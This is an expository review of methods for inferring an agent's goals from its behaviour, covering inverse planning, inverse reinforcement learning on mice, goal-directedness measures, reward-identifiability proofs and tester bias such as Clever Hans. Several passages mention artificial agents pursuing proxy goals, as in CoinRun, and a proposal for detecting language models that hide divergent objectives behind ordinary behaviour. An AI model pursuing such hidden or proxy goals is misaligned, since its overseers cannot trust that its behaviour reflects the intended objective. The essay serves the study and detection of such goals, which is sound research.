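The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because a dot's goal is obvious when it heads straight for something. The rule failed in the third experiment, where the routes often passed through the same unmarked spot. People who noticed this expected the dot to pass through that spot again, even from a new starting place.

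No single version of inverse planning did best throughout, so a tester has to decide what kinds of goal to allow. A tester who allows too many can explain any path perfectly by supposing that the agent wanted to visit every square on it. Baker and colleagues avoid this by giving more complex goals lower prior probabilities. A goal that includes a stop on the way is then the better explanation only if the detour is long or the agent makes it repeatedly from different starting places.

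The correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The experimenters drew the dots' paths, so the dots had no goals, and they told participants to think of the dots as intelligent. People and an inverse planner might both watch CoinRun's training levels, agree that the agent wanted the coin, and both be wrong.

### What risk shows about value

An observer can also infer how much an agent values a goal from what it will risk to reach it. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, tested whether infants do this. They first showed 32 infants, about 13 months old, a ball falling into three trenches. It stayed intact in the shallow one, broke in the medium one and shattered in the deep one. The infants then watched an animated character that jumped a shallow trench to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one for it. For another target, the character jumped the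 medium trench but refused the deep one.

If the character jumps only when a target is worth more than the danger, then

danger(shallow) < value of first target < danger(medium) < value of second target < danger(deep).

The second target must therefore be worth more, even though the character has never chosen between the two targets. All the jumps were equally wide and looked identical, so the answer could not come from differences in effort or movement.

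The researchers then removed the trenches and had the character choose. Infants looked for 24.6 seconds on average when it went to the target it had risked less for and 21.5 seconds when it went to the one it had risked more for (p = 0.039), which suggests that they expected the second choice. The difference was modest, and only one of the study's experiments with infants over a year old tested this inference. Two others found that infants of that age expect a character to avoid danger. Ten-month-olds did not consistently succeed at either task.

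The same inference could mislead someone watching an artificial agent. Unless training has taught the agent to avoid deep trenches, it may jump them as readily as shallow ones. The observer would then think the agent wanted the target across the deeper trench more, even though the depth made no difference to the agent.

### Computing a whole reward function

Inverse planning chooses from a list of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning works without such a list and computes a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Stuart Russell suggested when he introduced the method that it could help to model human and animal behaviour. In an early application, engineers computed a reward function from expert helicopter flying and used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

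A common version starts with a guess at the reward r(s) in each situation s. The program uses this to calculate a value for every action,

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln Σ exp Q(s′, a′),

where the first sum is over the possible next situations s′ and the second is over the actions a′ available there. The logarithm of the sum works as a softened maximum, so an action is valuable if it leads somewhere with good options. The program then converts the values into probabilities,

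π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

and checks how probable the recorded actions are. It adjusts the rewards to make those actions more probable and repeats the process until it can't improve the fit.

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow applied a version of this to mice in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. Another laboratory had recorded the mice over seven hours, during which they could freely enter a dark labyrinth with 127 locations from their home cage. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end. The other ten had not been deprived of water, and their labyrinth had none.

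A single fixed reward function can't explain a trip to the water and back. At the same junction, the mouse turns towards the water on the way in and towards home on the way out, but fixed rewards would give each turn the same probability both times. Ashwood and colleagues therefore combined several maps of the labyrinth, each giving a reward for every location, and let their weights change slowly during the trip:

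rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a map, and each α is the weight of that map at time t. The program had to find both the maps and the weights from the mice's movements.

For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at home. The water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and a map the researchers called "explore", which had rewards in many parts of the labyrinth and a very low one at home. On trips the researchers had set aside for testing, these changing rewards predicted the mice's movements far better than two standard methods with fixed rewards.

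The water map is encouraging because nobody had given the program the water's location. The method also accurately recovered rewards that the researchers had set themselves in a simulated grid. The "explore" map is harder to interpret. Its especially high reward at a place near home could mean that the mice wanted to explore, but a habit of running out of the cage and past that place would produce a similar map. The program finds rewards for any regular behaviour, whether or not the animal is acting for an outcome.

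The researchers also selected which trips to analyse. From the more than 1,000 trips made by each group of ten mice, they used an algorithm to pick about 200 similar ones. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, see this need for similar trips as a serious limitation. Their method divides a long recording into stretches and gives each its own reward function. It also takes into account where the animal has just been. A mouse still close to the water has probably just drunk and will look for something else, while one far away may be getting thirsty again. On two sets of animal data, this method did better than versions that ignored the animal's history.

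Researchers can rarely compare an animal's computed rewards with anything but its behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares computed rewards with dopamine that other researchers had measured in the brains of mice, which were moving freely in an arena without any reward from the experimenters. The average rewards computed from 159 sequences of behaviour correlated weakly with the dopamine, at about 0.3, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. A perfect reward function might not correlate much more strongly, because many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals reward-prediction error and not reward itself.

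For artificial agents, Brown and Young used a simplified form of the same idea, computing scores from the objects their maze agents reached first and not from the agents' routes. Inverse planning could also use the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, since it could distinguish an agent that walked most of the way to a red cross from one that wandered about.

A tester can infer the wrong goal from an agent's route, however, if the agent doesn't plan as the tester assumes. Edvardsen and colleagues' simulated navigator, for example, got stuck behind a curved wall. A tester who assumed that it was good at finding routes would have concluded that it wanted to be there. To avoid this error, the tester has to find out how well the agent can plan, but theorists have proved that behaviour alone cannot always separate an agent's goal from its mistakes in pursuing it.

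### An observer that learns

A tester can train a network to predict what agents do instead of writing a planner by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built an early example, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It uses an unfamiliar agent's moves in a few small grids to predict what the agent will do in a new one.

ToMnet has three parts. The first compresses the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes what is distinctive about that agent. The second does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third uses both lists to predict the agent's next step, the objects it will collect, and the places it will visit. ToMnet trains on many agents, so it learns what agents generally do and how to adjust its predictions for a new one.

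ToMnet's predictions depend on which agents it has trained on. In the simplest experiment, each agent had a fixed probability of taking each of five actions. In one population, most agents had one action that they took nearly every time, while in another, they spread their choices more evenly. Suppose an observer has seen an agent step left once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it will step left next is 96 per cent if it comes from the first population but only 25 per cent if it comes from the second. ToMnet learned to make predictions close to these ideal ones for the population it had trained on.

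In later experiments, the observer model learned to infer which objects an agent was after and how the agent balanced rewards against penalties. It also learned to predict agents that could see only part of their grid and acted on outdated information about where things were. This matters because, as Bennett pointed out, behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks. A mouse that walks to where the cheese used to be may want the cheese and not know that it has been moved. An observer that allows for this is less likely to conclude that the mouse wants to be in that place.

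ToMnet dates from 2018 and was tested on small grids, so its results are little evidence of how well a learned observer could do now. But a larger network would still need training examples that distinguish between the goals a tester cares about. ToMnet also describes an agent as a list of numbers, so someone still has to work out what goal, if any, the numbers represent.

### Is there a goal to infer?

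Inverse planning will name the most probable goal on its list even if the agent has none, unless the list also includes explanations without a goal, as in the corridor. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into the general comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralisation. Here an agent mostly takes efficient steps towards some goal, while a device follows some fixed rule. With equal priors,

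P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a small grid with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device chose its next move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the odds calculated from the published likelihoods.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
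|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was less likely to lead there. A tester can therefore get good evidence of a goal from an artificial agent that is not very skilled, provided that the goal is hard to reach by accident.

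The result for random moves shows a weakness in this method. Neither explanation predicted the moves well, but their probabilities have to add up to 1, so the device explanation got 92 per cent because it predicted them slightly less badly. A tester should therefore also check how well the more probable explanation predicts the path.

The result also depends on what kinds of agent the tester allows. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. An agent explained this path far better than a device did if agents could change their goals, but a device explained it better if agents had to keep the same goal throughout. The method also classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals an agent could have.

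"Agent" here means only that a goal is a good explanation of the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network can play well without searching ahead, by reacting to the current position. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The method would therefore favour calling it an agent, but this wouldn't show that the network acts for the sake of winning in Heyes and Dickinson's sense.

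### Measuring how strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a candidate goal helps to predict an agent's behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a candidate goal U,

MEG(π, U) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln P(action | situation, U, β) − ln(1/n)].

The sum is over the agent's decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each one. The first term scores predictions that assume Boltzmann rationality with goal U, and the second scores random guessing. The tester chooses the β that gives the best predictions, so an agent can make mistakes and still get a positive score.

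Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With the best β, the goal of getting cheese predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. A high score therefore means that the cheese matters to what the mouse does, but the tester has to check the sign of β to see whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

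A mouse that always goes right correctly scores zero for cheese if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. But if the cheese is always on the right, the mouse scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that wants cheese. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would score highly for the coin on its training levels. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the situations where the tester measures it, and suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from spurious ones.

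The score depends on the candidate goal even when the situation stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a windy grid with a cliff. They widened the rewarded area from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the actual reward function fell as the area grew, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. They then had a neural network search for the candidate goal with the highest score. This score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, and the search found a narrower goal, containing only those squares, that predicted the agent's behaviour better than the reward function its policy was maximising.

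A search can also go wrong if it allows too many candidate goals. If an agent's own actions count as possible goals, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score. The agent in the corridor would then count as wanting to go right, and the score would not distinguish a goal from a habit. If the search leaves out the outcome the agent is after, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a low score does not prove that an agent has no goal.

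MEG also can't always distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. This is useful when a tester can't wait for the final outcome, but it would not help to show whether the artificial fish followed their groupmates for company or for the unpredictable images.

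Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every way of moving gets the same cheese score, zero, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. The description is fair, but it is a weaker objection if MEG measures evidence of a goal, because a grid without cheese provides none. A tester has to put cheese in the grid, just as Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to make sure their mice could reach it.

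Their objection about detail is more serious, because a tester can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or have it for later. Tests can separate some of these candidate goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another piece, but nobody can test them all. The tester has to decide which differences matter, so the answer depends partly on the tester. Once the list of candidates is chosen, though, whether each one predicts the mouse's next move doesn't depend on the tester's opinion.

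Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for differences in ability. The tester measures an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, computes how well it could pursue a goal with those abilities, and compares this with how well it actually does. The navigator that got stuck behind a curved wall would then not be scored lower for failing to find a way round, because it lacked the ability to find one.

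## How much can behaviour settle, even with unlimited observation?

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning always produce an answer, but other answers may fit the same behaviour equally well. To find out how much of this ambiguity more data could remove, theorists imagine an observer who has watched an agent long enough to know its entire policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation. They then ask whether the agent's reward function is identifiable, meaning that such data could in principle single it out. In this work, "reward function" means what the agent values, which need not match the signal that trained it.

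### Different rewards, same behaviour

If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour an observer could see, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many other reward functions usually fit too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the observer a single answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the agent's actual reward function.

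An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can rule out a constant reward, because an agent that valued everything equally would act at random, but other ambiguities remain. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding the same number to every reward, as long as the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard these changes as a harmless choice of units. For example, it makes no difference whether four squares in a maze are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

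Reward shaping can change the rewards much more drastically without changing the behaviour. It gives each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a situation s′ now adds γΦ(s′) to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. If the potential is zero where the task ends, only the potential of the starting place remains, and that is the same for every route. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best, and that no other addition to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve them unless we know more about the environment.

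Suppose a mouse stands at a fork. The left passage leads to cheese worth 10 points and the right passage to bread worth 5. The mouse reaches either food on its second step, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the right passage has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of zero.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the left passage | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the cheese | 10 | 10 |
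| Entering the right passage | 0 | 9 |
| Reaching the bread | 5 | −5 |
| Return for going left | 9 | 9 |
| Return for going right | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the original reward, the mouse likes bread and doesn't care about the passage. With the shaped reward, it loves the passage and dislikes bread. Each route has the same return under both rewards, so the mouse will go left equally often under either.

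Watching the mouse learn might not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave identically. A mouse that favours the right passage early in training may be getting a reward for entering it, or may have started with high expectations of that passage.

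Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much ambiguity about an agent's rewards remains when the observer knows both its policy and the rule by which it makes errors. They proved that for any value function the observer picks, exactly one reward function is consistent with both that value function and the observed policy. For example, a grid of 100 squares with four actions on each has 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to 1. The observer can therefore choose 100 numbers freely, one for each square, and can't tell how much the agent values a square for itself and how much for what comes after it.

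### What more experiments can settle

Amin and Singh argue that an experimenter can remove much of the ambiguity by changing the environment. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. A maze with different walls can show that the agent does value y, and another can show that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

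If the experimenter could build any environment, a few experiments would be enough. The experimenter first pairs up the squares and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other square in the pair. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each round halves the number of squares that could be the best. A similar search finds the worst square. On each remaining square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability p and to the best one otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.3, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. For 100 squares, about 20 experiments would measure every value to within 1 per cent of the full range.

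No real maze can send an agent from any square to any other, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points, even for the best method they tried. They recovered the rewards effectively when a program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

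Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's policies at two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward function up to an added constant. For instance, at γ = 0.5 the original reward gives the mouse at the fork 5 points for going left and 2.5 for going right, so it still goes left. The shaped reward gives it 5 for left and 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 for right, so it goes right. But nobody can set a living mouse's discount factor, and changing an artificial agent's usually means retraining it, which may also change its goal.

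These results also require the agent to act optimally in each new environment, or to make errors according to a known rule. An artificial agent that gets lost in mazes unlike those it was trained in doesn't meet this condition, and an experimenter who assumed it did would misread its preferences.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. They treat a policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

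p(R) = π.

The planner p includes all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and wants to work out both p and the reward function R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Consider a mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese in every maze. At least four explanations fit its behaviour.

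| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach cheese | Picks the best actions for getting what it wants |
| To avoid cheese | Picks the worst actions for getting what it wants |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that leads to cheese |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Takes whichever move brings the most reward immediately |

The second explanation works because two reversals cancel out. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat that function's negative. If we give −p the reward −R, it does what p would do with −(−R), which is R. So (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

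In the corridor example, swapping the objects once distinguished an agent that wanted A from one that always went right. But the mouse's fixed rule could be "go to the cheese wherever it is". After every swap and in every new maze, that rule produces the same moves as wanting cheese. Testing in more environments therefore can't distinguish these four explanations, although it could distinguish many of the reward functions in Amin and Singh's experiments.

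Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the mouse's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. If the two fit the behaviour, the program can also generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that shortest policy program turns it into a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero. The explanation that the mouse wants nothing is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and so is the one in which it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the original.

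For a mouse that plans perfectly, wanting cheese may be just as simple an explanation as the alternatives, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem is worse for people, because a sensible account of a person has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, which takes extra information. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem, so it is less certain than the rest. The whole argument also depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, because one could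 design a language in which any chosen explanation is very short.

To choose between the explanations, the observer has to assume something about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. When a chess player loses, for example, we usually conclude that the player wanted to win and made a mistake, not that the player wanted to lose and succeeded. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in such judgements, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

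Requiring β to be positive adds a normative assumption to Boltzmann rationality, because it rules out an agent that systematically picks the worst actions. The goal-directedness measure MEG allows negative β, so it scores seeking and avoiding alike. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. A mouse that always avoids cheese would then get a negative score for cheese. This fits the ordinary view that the mouse dislikes cheese, but that view depends on assuming the mouse is competent.

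### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if one of the standard assumptions about the planner is correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the observer uses the inferred reward function only in the environment where they watched the agent. It may be unreliable in an environment that works differently or with another discount factor. For example, two reward functions for the mouse at the fork agreed at γ = 0.9 but disagreed at 0.5.

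Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the mouse has the original reward function and a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.9. The mouse goes left to the cheese. The observer considers a shaped reward with a potential of 500 in the right passage, so that entering the passage earns 450 points and reaching the bread loses 495. At γ = 0.9, going right has a return of 450 − 445.5 = 4.5 and going left has a return of 9, so this reward function correctly predicts that the mouse will go left. But at the mouse's real discount factor, going right would be worth 450 − 440.55 = 9.45 and going left only 8.9. An observer who accepts this reward function therefore attributes wants to the mouse that it would satisfy better by going to the bread.

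Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error in the discount factor is, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two have almost nothing in common and 1 means they are exact opposites. No error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

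The same is true of errors about how the environment works. Suppose an observer thinks that a lever delivers banana half the time and lettuce the other half. A pull is then worth 6 on average whether the agent values banana at 10 and lettuce at 2 or the reverse. If the lever really delivers banana 60 per cent of the time, a pull is worth 6.8 in the first case and 5.2 in the second.

These worst-case proofs show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the behaviour, not that a program would usually choose it. Most people would reject rewards of 450 and −495 for a mouse choosing between bread and cheese, but that requires another assumption about which rewards are likely. Skalse and Abate also found that Boltzmann rationality tolerates several other kinds of error, while the assumption that an agent is perfectly optimal tolerates none. An observer should therefore test whether an inferred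 reward function predicts what the agent will do in situations that weren't used to infer it.

### Does the theorem apply to artificial agents?

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, and nobody knows exactly how people plan. The developers of an artificial agent, however, know its network architecture, its training algorithm, and the reward function and discount factor used in training. This knowledge helps rule out some of the rival explanations.

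The reversed explanation is the easiest to reject. If training rewarded a mouse agent for reaching cheese and it now reliably goes to cheese, it could in principle hate cheese and choose actions that work against its own preferences. But training would then have had to produce two faults that cancel each other out, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Knowing how the agent learned therefore supports the normative assumption that it acts to achieve its goals, which its behaviour alone could not justify.

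The training settings also give the tester a reasonable first guess about the planner. Wispinski and colleagues' foraging agents, for example, behaved roughly as if they discounted future rewards at the rate used in training. A rough match may not be enough, however, given what Skalse and Abate proved about small errors.

Knowing how an agent was trained is less useful for telling a proxy goal from the intended one, as CoinRun showed. But both explanations assume the agent is competent, so a tester can use a test that distinguishes the two goals without first settling how well the agent plans.

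The fixed rule is harder to dismiss for an artificial agent than for a person, because a trained policy network is a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. But "go to the cheese wherever it is" could describe a network that works out routes to the cheese, or one that has learned a separate reaction to each arrangement of walls. Calling both "a planner that ignores its reward" hides whether the agent acts for the sake of the outcome, which is the difference that matters to Heyes and Dickinson. We also can't tell from the architecture, since the same kind of network might learn either method.

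All four explanations predict that the mouse will reach the cheese in every maze. The theorem therefore still allows a tester to establish that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about an outcome across changed circumstances, which is the first half of the definition of a goal. It limits what behaviour can establish about the second half, that the agent acts for the sake of that outcome. Any of the four explanations is enough to predict the mouse's moves, but someone who wants to give the mouse what it wants needs to know which one is true, because they should provide cheese if it's the first and take it away if it's the second.

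### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property that a measure could discover. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits an agent, so it depends on both. They base part of their argument on Dennett's intentional stance, which MacDermott and colleagues adopt. If attributing a goal is justified by how well it predicts behaviour, two goals that predict it equally well are equally justified. A researcher who accepts this can't also claim to have measured the one goal the agent really has.

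They also give examples in which the answer depends on how the researcher models the situation. In one, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves. Random movement and a determined search for the hole then look the same, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole depends on how the researcher defines its choices.

In another example, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To find out, the other mouse would have to reason about what the first expects it to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically.

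MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if they differ in their first move and therefore spend their time in different parts of the environment.

These objections are convincing against anyone who claims to have found an agent's goal without saying which candidates they considered and where they tested them. They are much weaker against a measure that is relative to a stated goal and environment, as MEG is. Brown and Young, for example, decided to describe objects by colour and shape, and another researcher might have used different features. But that decision didn't guarantee that their scores would predict most of the agents' preferences in unseen pairs, because the agents could have chosen differently.

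Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings. They suggest putting agents in realistic simulations and studying how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first deciding what the goals are. This could reveal a goal that nobody had thought to list. But to check that the agent really pursues it, a researcher would still have to state the goal and what else could explain the behaviour.

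### A proposed science of motivations

*From personas to intentions* (2026) responds to the same ambiguity by proposing a science of motivations. The paper is mainly about language models, but the problem it describes also arises in mazes and platform games. Two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives, and the difference may matter only in rare and important cases. The paper therefore recommends combining observations of ordinary behaviour with interventions that make rival motives lead to different actions, and with evidence from inside the model.

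One proposed research programme would reconstruct a model's priorities, including which takes precedence when two conflict, from its behaviour, its explanations of that behaviour and its internal activity. This would be a counterpart to inverse reinforcement learning, but the proposal doesn't yet show that the method works. For an agent without language, researchers could still use behaviour and internal activity.

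Moving the coin or changing the walls reveals more of an agent's policy, which can rule out a proxy goal. But even the complete policy would fit all four explanations of the mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to what an observer can infer from the policy, so it doesn't place the same limit on evidence about how the network computes its moves.

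## How do testers and test conditions mislead?

The proofs about identifiability assume that the observer knows an agent's whole policy. Real testers see a limited number of trials, which they have usually designed, run and scored themselves. They can misidentify the agent's goal even when its behaviour could have revealed it.

### The horse that watched the questioner

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, spell and do arithmetic, answering questions by tapping a hoof. Some leading experts on animal behaviour believed his abilities were real. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests that showed how Hans produced his answers.

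Pfungst tested Hans on each kind of problem both with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. When someone showed Hans a number on a card, he tapped it correctly in 98 per cent of 42 tests if the questioner knew the number, but in only 8 per cent of 49 tests if nobody did. For addition, two people each whispered a number into his ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

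Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right in 89 per cent of tests when he could and 6 per cent when he couldn't. Pfungst found the cue by watching the horse's owner, von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without meaning to, and onlookers who didn't know about the movements never noticed them. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by moving his own head at the right moment.

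When the questioner knew the answer, the jerk of the head came at the right number of taps, much as the coin in CoinRun came at the end of the level. Only the tests in which nobody knew the answer separated the jerk from the right number.

Earlier tests had missed this because their controls didn't work. With smaller blinders, Hans kept trying to look round the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner. He got 72 per cent of those right, but only 24 per cent of the 25 in which he had certainly not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which raised Hans's apparent success rate without seeing the questioner from 24 to 53 per cent.

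Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people asked silently. When he tested this by blocking the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, and when he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst had not silently asked the question. Von Osten's expectations had apparently affected his own movements and so produced the results he predicted.

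### Keeping expectations out of the test

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, argues that a person who knows the right answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He complains that many researchers still do both, and he rejects the defence that the experimenter looked straight ahead. He also cites a study of dogs trained to find drugs or explosives, in which handlers reported more alerts at places where they wrongly believed there was a scent. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that this can happen because handlers linger where they expect a target and hurry past places where they don't. Working the dog off the lead reduces these cues but does not remove them all.

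*Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs* describes a blind test in which the owner stood with eyes and ears closed, singing loudly, while someone else got the dog to perform an action. The owner then took over without knowing what the action had been, and so could not hint at it.

A game agent can't see the tester, because it receives only the inputs that the game provides. But a robot with a camera might respond to a tester who steps towards the correct shelf, or who reaches for the stop button when the robot makes a mistake. Even in a game, a tester's expectations can affect which levels they pick and how they score an agent that passes close to a coin without touching it. To limit this bias, a program can choose the levels at random, and someone who doesn't know what training rewarded can score the recordings.

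Machines can also pick up cues that don't come from a person. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares Hans to networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people do. The networks' accuracy collapses after changes to the photographs too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture. The virtual chicks that followed the background instead of the object had a similar problem.

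### How readily people see goals

People see goals in almost anything that moves. In a 1944 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost everyone described it in human terms, such as chasing and fighting.

In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from watching a reinforcement learner. In their first study, nine people watched recordings of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling in, and said aloud how they thought it was learning. Of their 264 remarks, 23 (about 9 per cent) were about the agent's goals, 36 were about what it knew and 50 were about how it made decisions. The researchers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged such remarks.

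In the second study, 34 people watched six videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine. The videos came from early, middle and late stages of training. This time the researchers asked directly what goals the robot had. Only 4 of the 365 statements in the replies said that it had none, although a third of the videos showed robots that had barely begun to learn. But the question implied that the robot had goals, and the participants had already read what each robot was supposed to do. The 9 per cent from the first study is a better guide to how often people mention goals unprompted, though it comes from only nine people.

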